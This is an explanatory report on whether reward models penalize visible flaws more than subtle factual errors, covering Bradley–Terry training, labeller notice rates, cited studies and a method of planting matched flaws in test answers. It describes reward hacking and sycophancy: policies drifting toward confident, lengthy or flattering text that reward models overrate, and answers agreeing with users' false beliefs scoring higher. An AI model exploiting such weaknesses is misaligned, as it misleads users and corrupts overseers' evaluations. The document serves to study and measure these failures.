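# Do Reward Models Punish Conspicuous Flaws More Than Subtle Factual Errors?

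## What a reward model scores, and what "conspicuous" and "subtle" mean

A reward model is trained to give an answer a score meant to predict how good people would judge it. Developers use that score in place of human judgement because no team of people could grade every answer a language model produces during training. The score is a useful substitute only to the extent that it falls when an answer gets worse. Conspicuous flaws, such as a broken table or a reply that stops halfway, are easy to notice. Subtle errors, such as a wrong date or a false step in a proof, can go unnoticed in fluent prose until somebody checks, and they may do the reader more harm. The question is whether reward models lower the score more for conspicuous flaws than for subtle errors.

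*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives an example that shows why researchers suspect these models punish conspicuous flaws more than subtle factual errors. One model scored three short answers about Schrödinger's cat, the imagined cat in a sealed box with a radioactive atom. The correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. The same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" scores 4.47, although entanglement is a different phenomenon, in which the state of one particle affects the state of another. A longer version that keeps the false word and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scores highest, at 4.66.

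The error lowered the score by 0.01, while a clause that corrects nothing raised it by 0.19. This example was chosen to illustrate a problem, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Reading the three numbers correctly also takes some knowledge of where they come from.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which answer a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example about the president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which is more up to date and also longer and more cautious. The label does not record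 which of these qualities led to the preference.

Labels also don't show whether the chosen answer is correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Annotators commonly mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta used the strength of preference as a margin in training for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. A pair that differs by a typing error therefore gets the same kind of label in a typical training set as a pair that differs by a dangerous instruction.

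The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people's choices reflect the scores with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

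The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with a small component that returns a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

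loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two answers tie, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05, and if the chosen answer trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the network most when it ranks a pair the wrong way round, and very little once the chosen answer is well ahead.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning alone. The meaningful quantity is the reward drop, which is the reward of an original answer minus the reward of a changed version of it. Training pairs always share a prompt, so training gives no such basis for comparing the scores of answers to different prompts.

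*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained the scorer in the cat example to predict ratings on several attributes, including helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The final reward is a weighted sum of those predictions. The gap of 0.01 is therefore not a Bradley–Terry gap, and it would be a mistake to put it through the logistic function to get "50.25%". Comparing the 0.01 with the 0.19 is still fair, since both come from the same model on the same scale.

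### How a score changes what people read

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process can drift towards text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model, so developers usually maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

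The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). With τ = 0.1, for example, the cat scores would raise the odds of the correct answer against the short wrong one by about a tenth, and multiply the odds of the long wrong answer against the correct one by six.

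Best-of-N selection involves no training. The system generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Given the three cat answers, it keeps the long wrong one. Increasing N does not fix this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality rises and then falls as N grows, because generating more answers also produces more that score well without being good.

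Best-of-N uses only the order of the answers, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10, while reinforcement learning responds to the size of the lead. A reward model could rank every sound answer above its flawed version and still subtract so little for the flaw that a small bonus for length or a confident tone outweighs the penalty.

### Kinds of evaluator

The reward models described so far give one number to a whole answer. Step-level reward models, often called process reward models, score each step of a chain of reasoning. Annotators or automatic procedures mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the marks. By contrast, Lambert notes that when a model is trained only on whether the final answer is right, errors in the reasoning never enter the training signal, so a solution that reaches the right number through a false step counts as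 fully correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore treats judging final answers and finding faulty steps as separate abilities that must be measured separately.

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. A widely copied prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench lists accuracy as one of six factors to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, and instructs the judge not to let length influence it. Other prompts set firmer priorities. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes the principle that an answer with any fabricated detail or verifiable major error ranks below one without such flaws, whatever its style or length, while minor imprecision is acceptable only when no better answer exists. A judge instructed to put accuracy first may still not grade that way. Developers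 can also split the task into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a judge assesses one by one before a formula combines the results into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend strongly on the judge.

Automatic checks use no learned judgement. A program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, or runs unit tests, which are short programs that try out a piece of code on chosen inputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, since a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost. How visible a flaw is to a reader doesn't affect this score. Code with a bug that no reviewer would spot loses all credit if the bug makes a test fail, but loses none if no test exercises the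 bug, and ugly variable names don't change the score in either case.

Automatic checks now dominate training for mathematics and logic, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), and learned rewards remain in use for open-ended requests, where no program can decide what a good answer is. The kind of learned reward is also changing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced conventional single-number reward models with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. In this setup, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics. Evidence about preference-trained reward models alone would therefore leave out a good part of current practice.

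### Visibility and severity

A conspicuous flaw is one that a reader can notice without outside knowledge or checking. A subtle error is a false statement or faulty step that reads well and that a reader can find only by checking. Both terms describe how easy a flaw is to find, not how severe it is. Severity is how much the flaw harms someone who relies on the answer.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
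|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | A typing error in a heading | Instructions for a medicine that break off before the maximum dose |
| **Hidden until checked** | A film dated one year too early | A fluent paragraph that gives ten times the safe dose |

If rewards depended only on harm, they would differ between the columns of this table but not between the rows. Reward models are suspected of also responding to visibility, which differs between the rows. Comparing the truncated medical answer with the misdated film could not test this, because the more visible flaw is also the more harmful one. It is more informative to compare flaws within a column, where harm is constant, or to compare the typing error with the tenfold dose, where the more visible flaw is the less harmful one. Existing benchmarks seldom allow such comparisons. RM-Bench, for instance, includes unsafe answers, which are usually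 easy to recognise, and wrong mathematics, which usually is not, but it does not match them for severity.

Visibility also depends on the reader. A physicist sees at once that "entanglement" is the wrong word, but most other readers don't. A study therefore has to specify a reader, such as an educated person without specialist training who has a minute to read, and then find out what such readers notice. It must not define "subtle" as whatever the reward model misses, because the claim that reward models punish subtle errors less would then be true by definition.

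### Three claims that need separate tests

Discussions of reward models often conflate three claims: that visible defects lower the reward more than hidden ones, that attractive style makes up for errors, and that subtle errors don't lower the reward at all. Each claim is about a different comparison, and each can be true while another is false.

Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points for a visible defect and 0.5 for an equally harmful hidden error, and adds 1 point for polished formatting. It penalizes both flaws, but it penalizes the visible defect more, and polished formatting more than offsets the penalty for the hidden error. If the model instead subtracts 0.5 for either flaw and still adds 1 for polished formatting, the formatting more than offsets either penalty, and the flaw's visibility doesn't affect the score.

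The cat example illustrates two of the claims. The gap between 4.48 and 4.47 shows an error that barely lowers the score, and the 4.66 shows extra length outweighing an error. The example doesn't test the claim about visible defects, because none of the three answers contains one. An answer with correct physics and a garbled sentence would have allowed that comparison.

Research papers also confuse these distinctions. RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, separates missing an error from preferring a style by comparing right and wrong answers in the same style as well as in different styles. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training judges, merges the two when it describes RM-Bench as pairing an answer that contains a planted error with a more polished alternative.

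Subtle errors do sometimes lower the score a reward model gives. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark, collected factual mistakes that language models made unprompted and others that they made when instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models had the most difficulty with the unprompted mistakes, and *RewardBench 2* concludes that reward models are good at detecting the induced ones. Induced errors may leave traces that natural ones do not, so this finding does not show that reward models penalize ordinary subtle errors heavily.

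The claim about visible defects, which is the question in this report's title, asks for a specific measurement. Start from a sound answer y. Make one copy with a visible flaw and another with a hidden flaw, and have people who know about both flaws confirm that they are equally harmful. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two reward drops:

[r(y) − r(visible)] − [r(y) − r(hidden)] = r(hidden) − r(visible).

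The original answer's score cancels out, so the comparison is whether the reward model scores the answer with the hidden flaw above an equally harmful answer with the visible one. For a Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1.5 points would mean a predicted 82% preference for the answer with the hidden flaw. Planting any flaw also changes the wording, which may shift the reward by itself. The researcher therefore makes control edits of similar size that leave quality unchanged, and subtracts their effect from each drop. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) shows that planting flaws is feasible. It inserted either a factual error or harmful content at chosen points in long answers, but did not match the two for severity.

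A difference clearly above zero, over many prompts and several types of flaw, would confirm the claim for the reward model under test. The result would be more troubling if a trivial visible flaw lowered the score more than a serious hidden one. A negative difference would refute the claim, as would one that was close to zero with a narrow margin of error or that disappeared once the flaws matched in severity. A wide margin of error would make the result inconclusive.

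Most benchmarks report the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. That share cannot show whether a reward model punishes conspicuous flaws more than subtle factual errors, because it ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. A reward model that deducts 3 points for every conspicuous flaw and 0.1 for every subtle error would score 100% on both kinds of pair.

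## How errors that labellers miss become small penalties

A reward model learns how much to penalize a flaw from how often labellers choose the answer without it. If labellers notice a broken table nearly every time but a wrong date only occasionally, the model will learn a large penalty for the table and a small one for the date, even if the wrong date does more harm.

### From notice rate to reward drop

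Suppose a labeller compares a sound answer with a copy that contains one flaw. With probability p the labeller notices the flaw and picks the sound answer. Otherwise the two answers look equally good, and the labeller guesses. The sound answer then wins with probability

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

Bradley–Terry training looks for rewards that reproduce this share. Setting σ(d) equal to (1 + p)/2 and solving for the reward drop d gives

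d = ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)).

If labellers notice a flaw 95% of the time, the sound answer wins 97.5% of comparisons and the flaw lowers the reward by 3.66. If they notice it 20% of the time, the sound answer wins 60% and the flaw lowers the reward by 0.41, about a ninth as much.

The formula doesn't include severity, so stating ten times the correct dose and dating a film one year too early get the same penalty if labellers notice both errors equally often. Severity could still matter indirectly if, for example, labellers read medical answers more carefully and so notice more errors. Having labellers rate how strongly they prefer an answer wouldn't fix this, because a labeller who missed the error can't rate how bad it is.

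When labellers compare two flawed answers, the severity of the flaws affects their choice only if they notice both. Suppose they notice a typing error in one answer 95% of the time, and notice that the other gives ten times the correct dose 20% of the time. Labellers who notice the dose choose the answer with the typing error. Most of the others see only the typing error and choose the dangerous answer, which wins 78% of the time if noticing one flaw has no effect on noticing the other. That corresponds to a reward lead of 1.27 for the dangerous answer. Comparing each flawed answer with a sound original instead implies a lead of about 3.3. No single set of rewards fits all these comparisons, so training produces a compromise, but both figures favour the dangerous answer.

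Assuming that labellers guess when they miss an error is also generous, because they still choose on some basis. If 70% of them prefer the flawed answer's style, the sound answer wins with probability p + 0.3(1 − p), and the drops change as follows.

| Labellers who notice the flaw | Reward drop if the rest guess | Reward drop if 70% of the rest prefer the flawed answer's style |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.66 | 3.32 |
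| 50% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| 5% | 0.10 | −0.69 |

A negative drop means the flawed answer scores higher, so training rewards the error along with the style. With this preference for style, labellers have to notice an error at least 29% of the time before the reward model penalises it. The same preference reduces the penalty for a flaw that nearly everyone sees by only about a tenth.

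Collecting more labels doesn't change these numbers, since they are what training would reach with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the argument a formal basis. It compares sycophantic answers, meaning those that agree with a user's false belief, to answers that correct the belief. The paper proves that if a reward model can reproduce the labellers' choice probabilities exactly, the average reward gap between the two groups has the same sign as the labellers' average log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability P are ln(P/(1 − P)).

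Averaging log-odds gives strong preferences extra weight. Suppose labellers favour the answer with an error by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The average log-odds favour the correct answer by 0.28. A kind of error that labellers usually miss can therefore have a penalty on average, although a reward model that fits each pair would still score the answer with the error higher in the nine pairs where it is hidden.

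When 60% of labels favour the sound answer, the reason is also unclear. Each labeller might catch the error one time in five, a careful fifth of labellers might always catch it, or labellers might mildly dislike the wording for reasons unrelated to the error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to identify a hidden mix of labeller types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Pairwise labels therefore cannot show that a minority saw a serious problem.

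In a large dataset, random lapses shrink the preference without reversing it, as the formula shows, but a bias that many labellers share can reverse it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about labellers in distress, argues from the Bradley–Terry model that such a systematic bias can persist after labels are aggregated and affect the reward. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular size of effect.

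### How often people notice errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early experiment that directly compared factual errors with more visible flaws. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but imitated a language learner's spelling or grammar. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit.

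In the United States, 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with 100 Elo points equal to about 0.58 reward points.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
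|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, facts correct | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar and above short correct ones. The lead over bad grammar was only 10 points, or about 51% of comparisons won, which is weak evidence that the crowd punished visible flaws more. The lead over short correct answers was larger, at 55 points, or 58% of comparisons won.

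The crowd rated answers with major factual errors only 7 points lower than answers with minor ones, while the experts rated them 132 points lower. Compared with correct answers, the crowd rated answers with major errors 66 points lower, or 0.38 reward points, which is what the formula gives when labellers notice a flaw 19% of the time. The experts rated them 270 points below correct answers, or 1.55 reward points, and rated answers with bad grammar 54 points below.

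The experiment did not match its flaws for severity, and many of the major errors were not subtle. One sample answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. A reader can doubt that advice without looking anything up, so the crowd workers' low penalty probably reflects inattention or indifference more than the difficulty of checking. Asking them to rate accuracy separately did not help much either. In Wu and Aji's accuracy ratings, short answers with major errors scored 955 and short correct answers 963.

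In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied errors that language models made without being told to. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

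In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The last two columns below show the crowd's rate of factual errors divided by the researchers' rate, and the formula's result for that ratio.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers | Implied notice rate | Implied reward drop |
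|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 1.29 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 0.43 |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 0.18 |

These notice rates are rough, because the researchers checked only a subset and the crowd may have flagged some sound answers, in which case the true rates are lower. Even so, an authoritative tone appears to have hidden most of the errors that workers would have noticed in a cautious tone. The workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so the low rates are not due to a lack of permission to check. The pattern was the opposite for formatting errors, which the crowd reported in 3.2% of answers when the model had no special instruction, while the researchers found none.

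A visible fault can also make an answer seem less accurate. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, as an attention check. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. If so, labellers penalize an answer for its visible flaw and also for errors they wrongly infer from that flaw.

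Evaluators also miss errors in answers from more recent chatbots. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. In the last round, the questions referred to things that do not exist, and the evaluators' only task was to report problems. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected, although they were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment. Across the rounds, they tended to treat long answers and numerous references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. Because there were only three evaluators, all from the research team, the study cannot estimate how often people notice such errors.

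### What labellers go by instead

The drops in the calculation are negative only if labellers prefer the style of the flawed answer when they miss its error. Several studies suggest that labellers do have such preferences. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall score. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove that tone raised the scores. But labellers in the experiment also missed more errors when answers were assertive, and if they prefer that tone as well, the small penalty for an error becomes a bonus.

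Citations give a more specific test, because a citation can look the same whether or not it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by users who compared chatbots that search the web. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

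*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges comparing answers to research questions preferred fewer citations in total, though more diverse ones. The judges also penalized answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. The two studies disagree about whether more citations help, but their findings on errors are compatible, because a reader can see a mismatched reference list on the page but must open the source to find that it contradicts the claim.

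A labeller who shares a user's misconception may mistake the answer that corrects it for the flawed one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this. To measure how public reward models score such answers, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while the corrections scored higher on the majority.

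Asking labellers to explain their choices may not expose the errors they missed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 50 participants using a method from psychology called choice blindness. Each participant chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of cases. One had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then saw an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". The 91% is not a rate of missed factual errors, because participants saw only one answer at that stage and the task tested whether they recognised their own choice. But the result suggests that a confident written reason is poor evidence that the labeller checked the answer.

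### How training strengthens surface cues

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced five surface cues from the labels into the reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each cue, they used a language model to make 100 pairs of answers in which only one answer exaggerated it. They had both answers rewritten so that traces of rewriting would not give the exaggerated one away. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences scored it.

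On these pairs, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models tended to favour them (+0.36). The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Vagueness is the feature closest to hidden errors. As Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so labellers may penalize them less.

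Labellers only slightly preferred some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when just one of the two answers contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, and the figure for list formatting was 65.5%. Part of the apparent amplification may arise even if a reward model learns these preferences accurately. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18, but if two answers differ in nothing else, a reward model with that bonus scores the one with jargon higher every time. The correlations and disagreement rates are based only on which answer scored higher, so they cannot show whether training also made the bonus larger than the labels justified.

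A bonus that matches the labels can outweigh the penalty for an error. The 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a bonus of 0.64. This is larger than the 0.41 penalty for an error that labellers notice 20% of the time, but smaller than the 3.66 penalty for a flaw that they notice 95% of the time. The comparison is only illustrative, because answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

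To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature. They then trained the models further on a mix of ordinary preference data and these pairs, with the original chosen answer still marked as better. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. This training can lower the bonus for style, but it doesn't help labellers notice errors, so the penalty for hidden errors remains small.

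A labeller who notices an error 20% of the time and otherwise guesses will mislabel 40% of pairs. In the choice-blindness study, Wu also tested how mislabelling affects reward models by training them on a public dataset of 160,800 pairs in which some "chosen" and "rejected" labels had been swapped at random. The average reward gap between the better and worse answers halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% swapped for one with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy, the usual measure, hardly reflected the damage at first.

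As more labels were swapped, reward became more closely tied to length. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of them swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half swapped, which leaves no information about quality, it fell to 0.15 because the scores were bunched together. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was then at its highest, 0.39. Wu compares this 0.39 with the original 0.16, but they are different measures, so the rise in the Pearson correlation from 0.16 to 0.29 is safer evidence. Even those correlations pool answers to different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not make rewards comparable across prompts.

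Random swaps probably understate the problem for subtle errors. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models lost nearly all of the signal, but they kept most of it when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the largest gaps. A sound answer and a copy with one subtle error are likely to have a small reward gap, so labellers' mistakes tend to fall on the pairs where swaps do the most damage.

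### When a reward model can do better than its labellers

The argument fails if labellers find the errors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the ratings imply that experts noticed about 65% of major factual errors, while the crowd noticed 19%. The experts also penalized those errors five times as much as bad grammar. A reward model trained on such labels should penalize serious factual errors more than visible language mistakes. Labellers who check claims against sources, or who receive a list of the errors, could produce similar labels without being experts. Comparisons between flawed answers also become informative, because a labeller who sees both the typing error and the tenfold dose will prefer the answer with the typing error. Finding errors this reliably is expensive, however, and a high notice rate may not last, since answers can become harder for people to check once a policy is trained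 for their approval.

The argument can also fail because the reward model starts with knowledge from its underlying language model, which was trained on far more text than any labeller has read. The calculation treats each kind of flaw separately, but a network may represent many false statements in a similar way. If labellers catch enough of them, training may lower the reward for falsehood in general, including falsehoods that no labeller noticed. But a network that cannot distinguish entanglement from superposition will not penalize an answer for confusing them, however good its labels are. Stored knowledge also doesn't help with errors that can only be checked against something outside the answer, such as a wrong description of a file that the reward model never sees.

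Direct evidence for this kind of generalization would require a reward model that penalized an error its labellers had demonstrably missed. The larger model in Wu's study tolerated about twice as many wrong labels as the smaller one, which fits the idea that a more capable network can recover more than its labels show. But the two models also differed in architecture, and the wrong labels were random. Labellers who consistently prefer fluent falsehoods create a pattern, which a more capable network may also learn better.

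## Building test answers with matched visible and hidden flaws

Labellers' habits explain why a reward model might penalize hidden errors too lightly. To test whether a particular model does this, researchers need sets of answers with precisely known flaws that are equally harmful but differ in how visible they are. Ordinary preference data contains no such sets, so researchers make them by adding flaws to sound answers in controlled ways.

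### Mutation testing

The method comes from software engineering, where programmers use it to measure how good their tests are. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests again. The changed program is a mutant, and the rule that produced it is a mutation operator. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails. Otherwise the mutant survives, which usually means the tests have a gap. The share of mutants killed is the kill ratio.

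Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect the program's behavior. For whole numbers, "x is greater than 0" and "x is at least 1" are the same condition, so no test can tell them apart. No general procedure can identify all of these equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language-model judges. They took 50 written descriptions of software systems, each paired with a class diagram (a chart of the system's concepts and their relations). They damaged the diagrams with eleven types of edit, such as removing a concept or adding one from an unrelated field, to produce 547 mutants. A mutant counted as killed if one of the problems the judge reported matched the planted defect.

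Across six combinations of model and prompt, the kill ratio was 82.4% overall, 97.8% for properties that belonged to an unrelated field, and 62.3% for missing properties. Delcourt and colleagues point out that a test set full of obvious mutants makes a judge look better than it is at finding subtle defects. A study of visibility therefore has to report results for visible and hidden flaws separately.

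Reward models don't pass or fail an answer, so a researcher would have to define "killed" to compute a kill ratio. It is better to record the reward drop for every mutant and keep the kill ratio for judges that list faults. If a mutant counted as killed whenever it scored below the original, the kill ratio would ignore the size of the drop, as benchmark accuracy does.

### Planting one flaw at a time

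The starting answers have to be correct, because an edit meant to add a flaw could otherwise remove one. For example, removing a superfluous concept from a class diagram repairs the diagram. For factual answers, somebody has to check every claim against a source and discard answers with claims that the sources don't settle.

The next step is to write the operators. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model apply four operators that suit hidden errors.

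| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Swap cause and effect | Inflation led the central bank to raise interest rates → the rate rise led to inflation |
| Omit a crucial detail | A command that deletes inactive accounts → a command that deletes all accounts |
| Swap a name or number | The right programming library → a related but wrong one |
| Reverse a condition | Install only if the user is an administrator → install only if the user is not |

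These errors all read naturally, but the wrong library will probably cause an error message, while the altered command destroys data. An operator can therefore reliably produce hidden errors that differ greatly in severity.

A program can also make the edits. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a test of judges that grade mathematical reasoning, used a program to replace numbers with near misses by shifting a value by one or two, swapping two digits or changing a single digit. Language models can introduce more complex errors, such as a reversed causal claim, but they usually regenerate the whole answer and may change its length or fluency. Researchers can compare each copy with the original word by word and discard those with such unintended changes.

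Each copy should contain only one flaw. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) made seven copies of a project, planted one error in each, and had every grader mark each copy three times. The unchanged project scored 95%, and only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially. When the project's code left out a latitude adjustment that its paper still described, the mark fell only to 90%. If one copy had contained all seven errors, its low mark would not have shown that most of them had little effect.

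*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each copy of a scientific paper, one of each type. That can work for reviewers who list the problems they find, but with a single reward, we can't tell how much each error lowered it.

Each flaw also needs its own control edit, in the same part of the answer if possible. A control edit is an equivalent mutant made on purpose. Subtracting its effect gives an adjusted reward drop:

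[r(y) − r(flawed)] − [r(y) − r(control)] = r(control) − r(flawed).

### Four flaws in an answer about paracetamol

Suppose someone asks what paracetamol is and how much an adult can take in a day. The verified answer reads:

> Paracetamol is a common medicine that relieves pain and lowers fever. It went on sale in Britain as Panadol in 1956. Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours. The maximum dose is 4 g in any 24 hours.

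Four edits fill the four cells of the visibility and severity table.

| Flaw | Edit | Visibility | Harm | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "lowers" becomes "lowres" | Easy to see | Little | "lowers" becomes "reduces" |
| Broken-off sentence | The last five words disappear | Easy to see | Serious | "is a common medicine that" disappears |
| Wrong year | "1956" becomes "1965" | Hidden | Little | "in 1956" becomes "during 1956" |
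| Wrong limit | "4 g" becomes "6 g" | Hidden | Serious | "4 g" becomes "4 grams" |

The two serious flaws can lead to the same overdose. An adult who takes two tablets every four hours takes 6 g in a day, which can damage the liver. The original answer rules this out with its limit of 4 g. The broken-off answer gives no limit, and the altered one permits 6 g.

The false limit is also consistent with the rest of the answer. If the answer had mentioned a maximum of eight tablets a day, a reader could have multiplied eight by 500 mg and noticed the contradiction, which would have made the error easier to see than the researcher intended.

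As an invented example, suppose the adjusted drops are 0.8 for the typing error, 2.5 for the broken-off sentence, 0.1 for the wrong year and 0.3 for the dangerously wrong dose limit. Visibility then adds 0.7 to the penalty for a harmless flaw and 2.2 to the penalty for a serious one. The reward model penalizes the wrong dose limit only 0.2 more than the wrong year, and less than the typing error.

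One answer could not establish this. The broken-off sentence also differs from the wrong limit in more than visibility, because it leaves information out instead of stating something false, and a reward model may penalize incomplete answers heavily regardless of how visible the flaw is. Each cell therefore needs several operators and many answers.

The closest matches come from using the same type of edit to create both flaws. In an answer about Panadol, for example, swapping two neighbouring digits can turn 1956 into 1965 or 1596. Both years are wrong, and the errors are equally harmless and the same size as edits. But most readers can tell without checking that 1596 is wrong, because it is centuries too early for Panadol.

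### Checking that the flaws are real

An edit meant to introduce a flaw can fail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators inspect 96 of their corrupted answers. The annotators confirmed the flaw in 92.2% of the 64 answers to hard prompts, mostly about mathematics and code, but in only 59.4% of the 32 pieces of creative writing. A new story has no correct name for a character, so changing the name need not make the story worse. The researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

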